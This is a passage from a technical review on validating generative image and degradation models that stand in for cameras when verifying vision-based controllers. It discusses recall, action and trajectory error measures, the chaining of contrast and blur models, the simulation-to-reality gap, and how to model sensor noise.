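The adversarial version seemed to produce only images of the gaps between the dashes. This is mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image that pass as real. Inspecting its images one at a time might not reveal the problem, because a gap between two dashes is a realistic view of a runway. The problem was visible in the recall curves, where the supervised network's curve lay above the adversarial network's because its distances were smaller and less spread out. The supervised network's worst match had the line at the runway's edge at a slightly wrong angle, in a state near the limit of the sampled range. The adversarial network's worst match lacked large parts of a centreline dash.

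A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changed from white to black, or to all 128 pixels being off by about 0.09. The measure does not distinguish between these cases, so it has the same weakness as pixel error. It is also hard to compute, because trying random latent values gives only an upper limit on $d_i$, and an untried value may match better. Katz and colleagues used the optimisation methods of a neural network proof tool, which can find the true minimum to within a chosen tolerance.

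Recall also does not penalise false images. A generator that could output every possible arrangement of 128 pixels would have perfect recall, but a proof would have to cover all the unrealistic images too. Katz and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when their first verification results showed that the generator often drew artefacts at latent values near the ends of their range. Recall had not revealed the artefacts, and it hardly fell when they removed them by cutting the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. They also calculated recall on the 10,000 training images, so it does not show how well the generator covers images it was not trained on.

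The network's estimates of offset and heading error scattered around the true values in a similar way for generated and simulator images. Taxi runs from nine starting positions also looked alike with both kinds of image, and all of them ended near the centreline. Katz and colleagues judged the similarity from plots and did not calculate a distance between the two sets of results.

### The mountain car's estimated position

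Waite and colleagues did put a number on it. Their main measure for the mountain car is the average of

$$\lvert h_e(y)-h_e(\hat y)\rvert ,$$

where $h_e$ is the state estimator. A difference of 0.05 in this measure has a clear meaning, namely 0.05 units of track, while the same difference in pixel error could mean almost anything.

They compared the estimates from the two kinds of image along test trajectories with varying severities. The text gives the number of trajectories as 2,000 and the caption of the error plot gives 1,000, with no explanation for the difference. The estimates stayed close under both degradations. The blur model's errors had the longer tail, but none exceeded 0.09, which is 5 per cent of the track. A separate comparison over 100 trajectories found that the clean-image model, too, was a very good approximation of the simulator. Waite and colleagues concluded that the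 models were accurate enough for a proof to be meaningful. (They also ran the contrast and blur models in sequence, over narrower ranges of severity.)

The "real" observations in their plots are simulator images that the researchers altered with Pillow's contrast rule or the three-copy blur rule, not photographs. The 5 per cent is therefore the error in imitating those two formulas.

The 0.09 is also only the largest error Waite and colleagues observed, so other positions and severities could produce larger ones. They mention that such measurements could yield a statistical bound but leave its use in verification to future work, and their proofs make no allowance for the 0.09. Whether that matters depends on where on the track the large errors occur, which they do not report. An error of 0.09 is one and a half columns of the small image and nearly half the width of the car's starting range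 (−0.6 to −0.4). Near the bottom of the valley, it might change when the controller reverses the thrust, but it would probably be harmless when the car is already climbing fast on the right-hand hill.

The two estimates can be close even when both are wrong. If blur leads the estimator to place the car 0.2 too far left in both images, the difference is zero. This is the appropriate result for judging the generator, because it has reproduced the effect of the blur. But an estimator that hardly responds to its input would also give a small difference, regardless of what the generator produced.

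The measure also depends on the weights in the estimator's first layer. That layer computes only 20 weighted sums of the pixels, so at least 580 of the 600 independent ways to alter an image leave the estimator's output unchanged. Another estimator would use different sums, so some errors that don't affect the first could affect the second.

### Actions, trajectories and failure counts

Some controllers map the image directly to an action without producing an estimate. For these, one can compare the actions, $\lVert h(y)-h(\hat y)\rVert$. This measure ignores image errors that don't affect the controller's action, but it can also hide errors when the action is at its limit. If the braking car's true image shows an obstacle 5 m away and the generated one shows it at 12 m, the controller may brake fully in both cases. Averaging the measure over many images also does not show whether the errors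 cancel or accumulate.

Comparing trajectories takes this accumulation into account. One run uses the simulator's images and the other the generated images, both from the same start, and the gap between them is

$$D=\max_{0\le t\le T}\lVert s_t-\hat s_t\rVert_1 ,$$

where $s_t$ and $\hat s_t$ are the states of the two runs at step $t$. The norm adds up the differences in all state variables, even though they have different units. For the mountain car, position covers a range of 1.8 and velocity a range of only 0.14, so the gap mostly measures position.

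A small gap between trajectories may be due to the dynamics as much as to the images. The taxiing aircraft steers back after a bad frame, so mediocre images can still give similar trajectories. A pole balanced on a cart instead magnifies small errors. The gap from one system therefore cannot serve as a standard for another.

Engineers can also count failures with each kind of image. Waite and colleagues compared crash rates between simulated and real runs of a model racing car, though that car steers by laser scans instead of images. Equal counts can be misleading, because the two sets of failures may start from entirely different states. Counts also need many runs when failures are rare. If 1,000 runs with each kind of image produce no crashes, either true crash rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

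### Training for the action as well as the picture

If the action is what matters, one can include it in the training. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) do this in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, for a network that maps a state to an image with no latent variables. The network, which they call a deterministic world model, is a clean-image model in the terms used so far. Geng also worked on the 2025 papers that replaced image generators with a bound on the estimator's error, and so knows the objections to generated images.

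If a generator has latent variables, a proof has to cover their whole range, which widens the set of possible images and, in turn, the sets of possible actions and next states in the control loop. In a comparison on a swinging pendulum, a generator with latent variables blurred the pendulum's outline and added noise to the background, even when the state barely varied. The deterministic model uses convolutional layers, which keep it to about 31,000 weights and biases. This is less than half as many as in Waite and colleagues' clean-image model, although the deterministic model produces larger images (96 by 96 pixels instead of 20 by 30).

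The training loss has two parts:

$$L=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,(\hat I_{ij}-I_{ij})^2+\lambda\,\lVert C(\hat I)-C(I)\rVert_2^2 .$$

$I$ is the simulator's image, $\hat I$ is the generated one, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width in pixels, and $C$ is the controller. The first part is a saliency-weighted pixel error, whose weights $w_{ij}$ are larger where the image matters more for control. The 2025 version gave the higher weight to pixels darker than a threshold, because the objects in these scenes are mostly darker than the background. An error on the car therefore counts for more than the same error in the sky, which addresses the problem of the missing car. The second part is the control-consistency loss, which penalises differences between the controller's actions for the two images.

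Geng and colleagues tested the model on four benchmarks: a pole on a cart, a pendulum, mountain car and a braking car. The model's mean squared pixel error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than that of a conditional adversarial generator, its action error was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower, and its trajectory gap was 1.2 to 50 times lower.

Mountain car gives the clearest evidence that pixel error alone is not enough to check generated images. Without the control loss, the model had a low pixel error but an action error of 0.248, on a scale where thrust runs from −1 to 1. Adding the control loss reduced the action error to 0.018 and the trajectory gap from 3.05 to 0.07 per cent. In this version of mountain car, a constant thrust error of 0.248 changes the velocity by 0.00025 per step. Ignoring gravity, this would shift the car by roughly 0.052 over 20 steps, or 2.9 per cent of the track.

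The gain from the control loss was much smaller in the 2025 version, which had only three benchmarks and measured the gap differently. It sorted the gaps from $k$ pairs of runs and took the one at rank $\lceil 0.95(k+1)\rceil$. If $k$ is at least 19, a new pair whose starting state comes from the same distribution has at least a 95 per cent chance of a gap no larger than this. For mountain car, this bound was 0.054 with the adversarial generator, 0.029 with the deterministic model and 0.022 when the control loss was added. The control loss helped in both versions, but the much larger improvement in the revised paper may not be typical.

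The four benchmarks also favour a deterministic model because their simulators draw one image per state, which leaves no variation for latent variables to represent. A deterministic model would lose this advantage on Katz and colleagues' runway. If half the images at a given offset show a dash in a certain place and half do not, the model minimises squared error by drawing the dash at half strength, which matches none of the images. Akinwande and colleagues object more generally that a model with one image per state leaves out the environmental variation that makes verification hard. A severity input would restore some of that variation, but only what the engineer has thought to include.

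### What a high control weight costs

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the action counts relative to the image. When Geng and colleagues raised it too far, the model began to fit the given controller instead of the camera.

The reason is that an action carries very little information about an image. For a small error $e=\hat I-I$ and a controller with a single output,

$$C(\hat I)-C(I)\approx\nabla C(I)\cdot e ,$$

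where $\nabla C(I)$ lists how strongly the action responds to each pixel. The control loss is close to zero whenever this one weighted sum is zero. A picture of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 independent directions in which it can be wrong, so 9,215 of them are left to the pixel term. With a large $\lambda$ the pixel term has little influence, and the network can draw the car in the wrong place as long as some other wrong pixels compensate.

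A second controller has a different $\nabla C$, so errors that cancelled for the first controller may not cancel for the second. This is a practical problem because engineers test controllers to improve them. If a test reveals a failure and they retrain the controller, the surrogate's measured accuracy no longer applies, and they have to check the surrogate again and perhaps retrain it too.

The check can also be circular, because once a model has trained on a controller's action error, a low action error for that controller is no longer independent evidence that the images are right. Testing on new states helps but does not solve the problem, since wrong pixels that happen to produce the right action may do so in those states too. It would be better to measure the action error with another controller that was not used in training, and to report the pixel error next to it. If the action error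 is low only for the controller used in training, the model has probably learned to produce images that work for that controller, not images that match the simulator.

### From the simulator to a physical camera

The runway and mountain car checks, and those by Geng and colleagues, compare a generator only with a simulator. If $y_{\text{cam}}$ is the image a physical camera would deliver in the same state and conditions, then

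$$\lVert h(y_{\text{cam}})-h(\hat y)\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(y_{\text{cam}})-h(y)\rVert+\lVert h(y)-h(\hat y)\rVert .$$

These checks measure only how closely generated images match simulated ones. Even when they match perfectly, both can differ greatly from real camera images. For example, if the simulator has no automatic exposure, its effects will be missing from both the simulated and the generated images. Geng and colleagues say in the revised paper that their certificates hold only for the loop with the generated images, and that the model may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

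*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulation that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, while one where the system fails when it would not on the road creates false alarms. The paper reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Fifteen used SSIM and 26 used collision rates, but only 61 combined measures from more than one of four families: sensor images and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes a broader comparison, using twelve image measures for the camera and a separate measure of the gap in behaviour. Even reporting measures from several families does not show that the image differences caused the differences in driving.

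Robotics researchers often run several controllers both in simulation and in reality and correlate the performance scores. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists this correlation among the standard measures. It is useful for choosing the best controller, but it cannot support a claim about the crash rate itself, because the correlation would be 1 even if every controller crashed exactly twice as often in reality as in simulation.

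Generated images can be checked against real photographs by comparing the driving actions each leads to. *AETHER* (2026), a test system that reconstructs recorded street scenes, measures the average distance in metres between the path a driving system plans from a rendered image and the path it plans from the real one. This works only along the recorded drive, where real photographs exist. For views three metres to the side, *AETHER* uses FID and detection accuracy instead. But a car in closed-loop testing will often leave the recorded path, particularly if degraded images cause it to steer badly.

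The most direct check is to drive the real vehicle. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports three runs of the same driving system in the real world, three with a standard simulator's images, and three with images from a reconstruction of the real scene. The reconstructed images gave trajectories closer to the real ones than the standard simulator's images did. Three runs per condition are few, and the paper calls the results preliminary, but the mountain car and runway studies lack this kind of evidence.

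Another approach is to keep the safety guarantee and test whether it still holds in a new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) aims to do this using the abstract model behind the guarantee, a prior belief about which models are plausible, and runs recorded in the new environment. For a degradation model, testers would have to record the runs in real dusk or with real motion blur, and measure the vehicle's state without relying on the degraded camera.

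## Why accuracy falls under combined and severe degradation

At dusk, the camera of a fast car has to cope with low contrast and motion blur at once. Waite and colleagues trained no network for this case. They fed the output of one degradation model into the other, a technique known as composition. It saves a lot of training, since ten separate degradation models would give 45 pairs at no extra cost. However, the chained models were only good enough over a narrower range of severities than each model on its own:

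| Models in use | Contrast | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast model alone | 0.3 to 2 | none |
| Blur model alone | none | 0 to 0.3 |
| Both in sequence | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.15 |

If every contrast level could be combined with every blur level, the chained range would cover 44 per cent of the combinations. The rest are washed-out or strongly blurred images, which are probably the ones a tester would most want. The range still includes high contrast, up to a value of 2.

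In a check of 250 trajectories inside the narrower range, the position estimates from true and generated images agreed about as well as they had for the single models. Waite and colleagues say that outside this range the quality "deteriorates for larger noise intensities", but they give no figures. They attribute the drop to both networks having trained only on clean inputs.

### Where the error comes from

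A short derivation shows what this explanation amounts to. Let $y$ be a clean image, $t_1$ and $t_2$ the true contrast and blur rules, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the networks that imitate them, all at fixed severities. The true combined image is $t_2(t_1(y))$ and the generated one is $g_2(g_1(y))$. Both can be compared with $t_2(g_1(y))$, which is what the true blur would make of the contrast network's output:

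$$\lVert g_2(g_1(y))-t_2(t_1(y))\rVert \le \lVert g_2(g_1(y))-t_2(g_1(y))\rVert+\lVert t_2(g_1(y))-t_2(t_1(y))\rVert \le e_2(g_1(y))+L_2\,\varepsilon_1 .$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the contrast network's error on a clean image, and $L_2$ is the largest factor by which the blur can magnify a difference between two inputs. The function $e_2$ is the blur network's error on a given input. In the bound, that input is already faded, but the blur network's error was measured only on clean images during training.

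The comparison can also use $g_2(t_1(y))$ as the intermediate image. Then $L_2$ is the sensitivity of the blur network instead of the blur rule, and $e_2$ is that network's error on the truly faded image. In the full loop, the clean-image model comes before both networks, so its error passes through both degradations and adds another term.

We can calculate $L_2$ for these two rules, measuring differences as root mean squares over the pixels. If the normalisation divides by 2, the blur rule averages three images. An average of three errors is never larger than the largest of them, so $L_2$ is 1, provided that $\varepsilon_1$ covers the images at all three positions. In the opposite order, the contrast rule leaves an error in the mean brightness unchanged and multiplies the rest by $\delta$, so $L_2$ is the larger of 1 and $\delta$, which is at most 2.

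The other degradation can therefore at most double one network's error, and low contrast does not increase it. Yet Waite and colleagues had to drop the low-contrast and strong-blur severities. The extra error probably came mainly from $e_2$, which fits their explanation.

$e_2$ could become large because the hills look the same in every clean image, so the blur network can store them as a fixed background and ignore the hills in its input. Its training does not penalise this. Given a faded image, such a network would draw the hills at full contrast and partly undo the fading. The car is also a problem because at a contrast of 0.5 it differs from its surroundings by only half as much as in training, and tanh units do not respond in proportion. Even at a blur of zero, the chain is not equivalent to the contrast model alone, since the blur network still has to reproduce a faded image.

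In the opposite order, the contrast network receives three faint cars instead of one dark one. At a blur of 0.15, the outer copies are two and a half columns from the car, so the three may still overlap and look like one wide car. At 0.3, they are five columns away. The input differs more from the training images as the blur grows, which would explain why the chain works at mild severities and fails at stronger ones.

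### The order of the degradations

For example, a pixel might show the car (brightness 0.2) in the unshifted image and white background (1.0) in the two shifted images. The mean grey is 0.6, the contrast is 2, and the blur weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Order | After one step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, then blur | 1.0, 0 and 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Blur, then contrast | 0.6 | 0.6 |

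If contrast comes first, the rule turns the three values into 1.4, −0.2 and 1.4, which clip to 1, 0 and 1 and have a weighted average of 0.5. If blur comes first, the weighted average is 0.6, which equals the mean, so raising the contrast does not change it. Clipping accounts for the whole difference, because without it the contrast-first result would also be 0.6. For this pixel, the difference between the two orders grows from 0 at a contrast of 1 to 0.1 at 1.5, and remains 0.1 at higher contrasts. Below 1 nothing clips, and the order makes no difference as long as all three images have the same mean.

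In their appendix, Waite and colleagues apply blur first when they describe the composite model, but contrast first in the equations for the full system and for the estimator's training images. The order hardly matters for their example trajectories, which use a contrast of 0.5, but it does matter for their proofs, which go up to a contrast of 2.

The order of blurring and fading matters even more if the blur's unexplained normalisation stretches every image to the full range from black to white. Blurring after fading would then cancel the fading completely, so every contrast below 1 would give the same final image. Anyone who rebuilds the models has to settle the order and the normalisation together.

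The physics of a real camera suggests an order for combining degradations. Fog acts on the light before it reaches the lens, motion blur builds up while the shutter is open, and clipping happens when the sensor saturates. *CoRE-UIR* (2026), which restores damaged satellite and aerial images, uses a similar order to build its training pairs. It applies fog, rain or dust first and then motion blur or low light, on the grounds that this matches how degradations accumulate in practice.

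Chaining the networks in different orders can produce different images even where the true combined image is the same in both orders, as it is for contrast below 1. If the two images differ by $d$, at least one of them is wrong by $d/2$ or more. Comparing them requires no true combined images, so this test would also work for degradations that nobody has recorded together. Agreement would not show that the chains are right, since both could have the same error.

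### The estimator as a yardstick

The position estimates are a doubtful yardstick here, because the chained models also made the 100,000 composites in the estimator's training set.

Suppose the blur network always draws the hills too dark in faded images. The estimator learns from those composites to ignore the hills and still report the right position. If it is also accurate on the true composites, both estimates will be close to the car's real position, and therefore to each other, even though the images look quite different. This agreement shows that the estimator is robust, but it is weak evidence that the generator is accurate.

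This problem affects the check on the single models less, because the estimator's training images with only one degradation came directly from the rules.

The bias could also go the other way, because an estimator that has adapted to the generators' quirks might do worse on true composites, which would make the difference larger. The generators may not even be the cause of the deterioration outside the narrower range. Waite and colleagues do not give the severities of the 100,000 composites. If those stayed within the narrower range, stronger combinations were new to the estimator as well as to the generators.

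Training a second estimator on composites made by the two rules would largely resolve the question. This would take little compute, since the rules run quickly and the estimator is small. If the second estimator also gave similar positions for true and generated images, the case for the chained models would be much stronger.

### Generator error and lost information

Severe degradation can also hide the car, and then even a perfect generator leaves the estimator little to read. One can separate the two effects by splitting the estimator's error on a generated image $\hat y$ into two parts:

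$$h_e(\hat y)-p=\big[h_e(\hat y)-h_e(y)\big]+\big[h_e(y)-p\big],$$

where $p$ is the car's real position and $y$ is now the true degraded image. If only the second bracket is large, the estimator fails on true images too, and a crash in the test is a real warning. If only the first is large, the generator is the more likely culprit and the crash may be an artefact.

For the mountain car, lost information does not seem to be the reason for the narrower range. A car of brightness 0.2 on a white background differs from it by 0.8. At the harshest excluded setting, with contrast 0.3 and blur 0.3, the middle copy still differs from the background by 0.12 and the outer ones by 0.06. An ordinary 8-bit image has steps of 0.004, so even the outer copies differ from the background by about 15 steps, and a good enough program could locate the car precisely. At a contrast of 0.01, the outer copies would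 differ by only 0.002, and rounding would mostly erase them. High contrast loses information sooner because it clips pixel values.

The gap between the two estimates can also grow without the generated images becoming less accurate. To get the same position from a car at 0.3 of its normal contrast, the estimator has to amplify differences in brightness by a factor of 3.3, which also amplifies the generator's errors. The same pixel error can then move the estimate more than three times as far as it would in a clean image.

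### Experiments on combined corruptions

*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) trained image classifiers on single corruptions and tested them on combinations. The six corruptions were contrast, blur, random bad pixels, inverted brightness, a quarter turn and a swirl, which together with the clean images made seven training domains. The test set had 160 ordered combinations: 30 of two corruptions, 40 of three, and 30 each of four, five and six. The experiments covered handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces.

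Mason and colleagues found that accuracy fell with each added corruption, and with five or six it was rarely better than guessing. The best approach in almost all cases was a modular network, with a separate part to undo each corruption. But this required knowing which corruptions were present, and the results varied a lot with the random seed. Mason and colleagues took their main results from one of three seeds, which they chose because it was the most instructive.

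Some of the pairs, such as an inversion and a quarter turn, lose no information, but the classifiers without modules did worse on every pair than a classifier trained and tested on clean images. A chained degradation model can therefore reduce accuracy by producing an unfamiliar combination, even when the image still contains all the information needed.

In an extra experiment, Mason and colleagues trained one network per corruption to turn a corrupted image back into a clean one, then chained the networks. Waite and colleagues later did much the same with networks that add corruptions. The restoration chains did rather poorly on two or three corruptions, largely because the result depended on the order of the networks, but with more corruptions they often beat every other method. *CURE* (2026) shows a similar problem in the older restoration method OneRestore, which gives visibly different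 results when it removes the same degradations in a different order. The paper's own method is more consistent, though the evidence consists of example pictures.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Additive Composition*, measured how far two degradations interact. They added the changes that haze and snow each make to an image and compared the sum with the change the two make together. In the compressed representation of an image-generating network, the sum differed from the true change by 33.0 per cent for haze and snow, and by 35.7 per cent for haze and rain. These figures come from single matched examples. A broader test on 200 scenes found that a fixed increase in snow changes the picture more when the scene is darker, while a fixed increase in darkness changes it less when there is more snow. This makes sense because white flakes stand out against a dark scene and cover part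 of it.

The result is evidence against adding effects but not against chaining models, because a chain passes the darkened image to the snow model, which can in principle react to the darkness. The snow model can do so correctly only if its training included dark images, which is the $e_2$ problem again. The result also means that a snow severity of 0.5 describes different changes at noon and at dusk, so testing each degradation separately provides little information about their combined effect.

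Inaccurate chains can still be useful for training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for composition because data with several simultaneous degradations are hard to obtain, and reports that classifiers trained with a composite model were nearly 25 per cent more robust than the baselines. Training only requires images varied enough to help, while a proof has the much stricter requirement that the generated images match the true ones.

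### Which remedy reduces which error

| Remedy | Effect on the error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate contrast model | Smaller $\varepsilon_1$ | Larger network in the loop |
| Less sensitive blur model, for example through more weight decay | Smaller $L_2$ for the network | May blur in the wrong place, so $e_2$ can grow |
| Blur model trained on faded images | Smaller $e_2$ | More training data |
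| One joint model for both | A single error replaces both terms | Images for many combinations of severities |
| Narrower severity range | Leaves out cases with a large $e_2$ | No result for severe conditions |

**Training on degraded inputs** is the obvious fix if $e_2$ is the main problem. It would have taken little compute for the mountain car. Combining each of the 20 contrast levels with each of the 20 blur levels at all 2,000 positions gives 800,000 images, and a random sample of those would probably be enough. The inputs can come from the contrast rule or the contrast network. If they come from the network and the targets are true composites, the blur network can also learn to correct the contrast network's mistakes, but it then depends on that particular contrast network, so the two are no longer freely interchangeable.

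An even simpler method works for these two degradations, but only because the blur has a formula. The loop already has the car's position, so one can run the clean-image and contrast models at all three shifted positions and average the results. No network then receives a degraded image, and the error is at most $\varepsilon_1$.

A joint model takes the clean image and both severities and returns the combined image. With 50 hidden units, it would have 60,750 weights and biases, compared with 121,400 for the two chained models, so it might make a proof easier. It is not known whether 50 units are enough for both tasks. *Instant Video Models* (2025), which adds small modules to image networks to steady their output on video, describes the same trade-off. Training one module on the expected combination requires knowing all the corruptions in advance, while single-purpose modules can be combined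 without further training.

*Towards a Universal Image Degradation Model via Content-Degradation Disentanglement* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that a joint model is feasible for photographs. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 pairs of clean and degraded images, using combinations of degradations that included blur, noise and compression. On 2,000 test cases, the network's images had an average structural similarity of 0.860 to the true degraded ones. The figure was 0.856 when the network took the degradation from a different photograph, so it separates the degradation from the scene quite well. But it needs an example image instead of a severity as input, and most of its internal values control several degradations at once, so an engineer could not easily specify a contrast of 0.5 and a blur of 0.15. The paper also does not compare the network with a chain of single-degradation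 models.

A joint model still has to handle combinations that its training left out. Tang and colleagues tested this for restoration with all 15 combinations of low light, haze, rain and snow at three severities, training on 11 and holding out four. Their model reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.37 dB on the held-out combinations, against 33.39 dB for the older method MoCE-IR. Its average over all 15 was 37.27 dB, which implies about 38 dB on the combinations it had trained on. Part of this gap probably arose because the held-out combinations were harder, since three of the four had at least three degradations. The drop is modest, which suggests that a joint model may not need every combination in its training data. However, this result may not carry over to generating degradation, which is a different task from removing it.

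Reporting a validated range shows readers where to trust the models, though it does not improve them. Waite and colleagues reported one and kept their proofs for the chained models within it. The range would be more useful as a map of severity pairs than as two separate intervals. The models might be accurate at a contrast of 0.4 with very little blur but fail with more, and separate intervals that include the higher blur would have to exclude that contrast entirely. The map should also specify the order in which the degradations are applied, since changing the order can change the image even at the same severities.

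Such a map requires many more tests as degradations are added, because $n$ degradations at $\ell$ levels each give $\ell^n$ settings, as Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) point out in *TESTNAV*. They tested an image classifier on all $6^4=1{,}296$ settings of noise, blur, brightness and pixelation, always applied in the same order. They then picked out the 27 settings for which no other setting both hurt accuracy more and left the images closer to the originals.

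The argument for starting with pairs of corruptions depends on how closeness is measured. With structural similarity, nine of the 27 had one active corruption, twelve had two, four had three and two had all four. Only 170 of the 1,296 settings have one or two active corruptions, so testing just those would find 21 of the 27. When Arif and colleagues measured closeness with KID, which like FID compares the features of two sets of images, the same 170 settings contained only 11 of the 27. Most of the other 16 had three active corruptions.

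## Random sensor noise

Sensor noise is random, so two photographs of an unchanged scene differ at almost every pixel. Contrast and blur, by comparison, always turn a clean image into the same degraded image at a given severity. The degradation models described so far take only a clean image and a severity as inputs, so they always return the same image for the same inputs. Their training also makes that image almost free of noise.

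### Why training averages the noise away

Let $t$ be one pixel of the noisy target, with mean $m$, and let $o$ be the network's output for that pixel. The input is the same whatever value $t$ takes, so a single $o$ has to serve for all of them. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(o-t)^2=(o-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(t).$$

The second term does not depend on $o$, so the best output is $m$. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train the mountain car models, has the same best output. It is linear in $t$, so its average is $-m\log o-(1-m)\log(1-o)$, which is smallest at $o=m$.

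Suppose a clean pixel is 0.4 and the noise makes it 0.3 half the time and 0.5 the other half. An output of 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.02, while an output of 0.4 has an error of 0.01. A network trained to minimize squared error therefore learns to return 0.4, the clean value, at every severity. A tester who used this network to simulate noise in the control loop would conclude that noise doesn't affect the controller.

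Clipping is a small exception. A black pixel cannot go below 0, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 raises its average to 0.008. The network can learn only one effect of the noise, a slight greying of the darkest and brightest areas.

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) used this effect in *Noise2Noise* to train a network to remove noise from photographs, with noisy photographs as both inputs and targets. The network still produced clean images, with an average score of 31.61 dB, compared with 31.63 dB when trained on clean targets.

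A degradation model for noise therefore needs a random input $z$. But if $z$ is unrelated to the noise in the target, the best output is still $m$ for every $z$, so the network learns to ignore $z$. The engineer has to either specify how $z$ enters the image or train the network in a way that ties $z$ to the target.

### Photon noise and readout noise

For the raw output of a sensor, physics supplies the formula. Photons arrive at random, and if a pixel collects $N$ of them on average, the variance of the count is also $N$. Let each photon add $a$ to the pixel's value. The mean value is then $I=aN$ and its variance is $a^2N=aI$. The electronics add readout noise of constant variance $b$, so

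$$\mathrm{variance}=aI+b.$$

With $a=0.01$ and $b=0.0004$, a white pixel corresponds to only 100 photons, so this is a dark scene:

| Brightness $I$ | Photon part $aI$ | Readout part $b$ | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.028 | 1.4 |
| 0.64 | 0.0064 | 0.0004 | 0.082 | 7.8 |

The brighter pixel has about three times as much noise but sixteen times as much signal. To generate a noisy image, one draws a photon count for each pixel from a Poisson distribution with mean $I/a$, multiplies it by $a$, and adds a Gaussian random number with variance $b$.

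The formula also gives a natural measure of severity, the factor $\delta$ by which the light falls. If the camera amplifies the image back to its old brightness, the variance becomes $\delta aI+\delta^2 b$, provided the readout noise arises before the amplifier. At a quarter of the light ($\delta=4$), the signal-to-noise ratio of the brighter pixel drops from 7.8 to 3.6.

*Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC* (Bhatt and Kaiser, 2025) measures $a$ and $b$ by photographing an evenly lit white board twice at each exposure and subtracting one picture from the other, which leaves only the noise. A straight line fitted to the noise variance plotted against brightness has slope $a$ and intercept $b$. For an iPhone 11 Pro at one sensitivity setting, the line fitted almost perfectly ($R^2=0.9995$).

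But the phone had smoothed the pictures of the board. Pictures of textured scenes taken with the same settings showed much more noise, so Bhatt and Kaiser had to correct $a$ using such pictures. Anyone who calibrates a robot's camera on a blank wall should check for the same problem.

When several degradations are combined, noise must be added after fog and motion blur. *RawMoment* (2026), which trains a network to sharpen blurred raw photographs, adds noise after blur and computes it from the brightness of the blurred image.

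Shrinking the image affects the noise even more. Each pixel of the 20-by-30 mountain car image averages 400 pixels of the original. With the values above, a white pixel has noise of about 0.10, but the average of 400 such pixels has noise of 0.005. A reimplementation that added the noise after shrinking would make it twenty times too strong.

This averaging requires the noise in each pixel to be independent, which is a fair assumption for raw data. But most controllers receive processed colour images, in which the camera has already mixed neighbouring pixels. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, measured noise in processed phone pictures and found it correlated between pixels, skewed and heavy-tailed. Shrinking an image removes less of this noise than the simple formula predicts.

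### Conditional variational autoencoders

When no formula is available, a conditional variational autoencoder can learn the link between the random input and the target. It consists of three networks. In each training step:

1. The encoder receives the clean image $c$ and the degraded image $t$, and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable.
2. The training program draws $z$ at random from that distribution.
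3. The decoder turns $z$ and $c$ into an image $g(z,c)$.
4. The prior network receives only $c$ and returns its own means $\mu(c)$ and standard deviations $\sigma(c)$.
5. The program adjusts all three networks to reduce

$$\tfrac12\lVert g(z,c)-t\rVert^2+\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{encoder's distribution}\,\Vert\,\text{prior}\big).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

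The encoder prevents averaging because its input includes $t$, so $z$ can carry information about which of the possible degraded images $t$ is. The KL term limits that information. Without this limit, the encoder could map each training image to a separate region of the latent space, and a random draw from the prior would probably decode to nonsense. After training, the tester discards the encoder, draws $z$ from the prior and decodes it.

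The decoder still averages over anything that $z$ does not encode. A few latent variables can encode the thickness of fog, but not 600 independent pixel errors. Wong and Kolter used these networks to learn image degradation. They left the three noise types out of their set of 15 common corruptions because noise resembles the unstructured perturbations that formulas already describe.

One generative model of handwritten digits with bounded pixel noise had 784 latent variables, as many as the image had pixels. Getting reasonable samples required reducing the weight of the KL term to a hundredth. The reconstruction error was still 0.27, compared with 0.04 for a model of rotated, rescaled and shifted digits. For independent pixel noise, a formula is clearly a better choice than a generative model.

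### What Wong and Kolter proved

Wong and Kolter define the set of degraded versions of a clean image as everything the decoder can produce from a ball of latent values:

$$S(c)=\{\,g(\mu(c)+\sigma(c)\,u,\;c)\;:\;\lVert u\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

They choose the radius $\varepsilon$ so that the ball contains the encoder's mean for every image in a validation set. They then state two exact requirements for a real pair $(c,t)$. For worst-case analysis, some image in $S(c)$ must lie within a given distance of $t$ (the "necessary subset" condition). For sampling, $t$ must have at least a given average likelihood over random $u$ in the ball (the "sufficient likelihood" condition).

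Their theorems show that low training loss implies both. Let $E$ be the average squared reconstruction error for the pair, let $K$ be twice the KL divergence, and let $r$ be the radius of the ball that contains a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard normal distribution. A ball of radius $Br+\sqrt K$ then contains a latent value whose image has a squared error of at most $E/(1-\alpha)$. The constant $B$ approaches 1 as the KL divergence approaches 0.

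The ball of radius $r$ around the encoder's centre holds a share $1-\alpha$ of the probability. If every latent value in this ball gave an error above $E/(1-\alpha)$, the average error would exceed $E$, so at least one value in it gives an error of at most $E/(1-\alpha)$. A small KL divergence means that the encoder's distribution is close to the prior, so a slightly larger ball around the prior's centre also contains this value.

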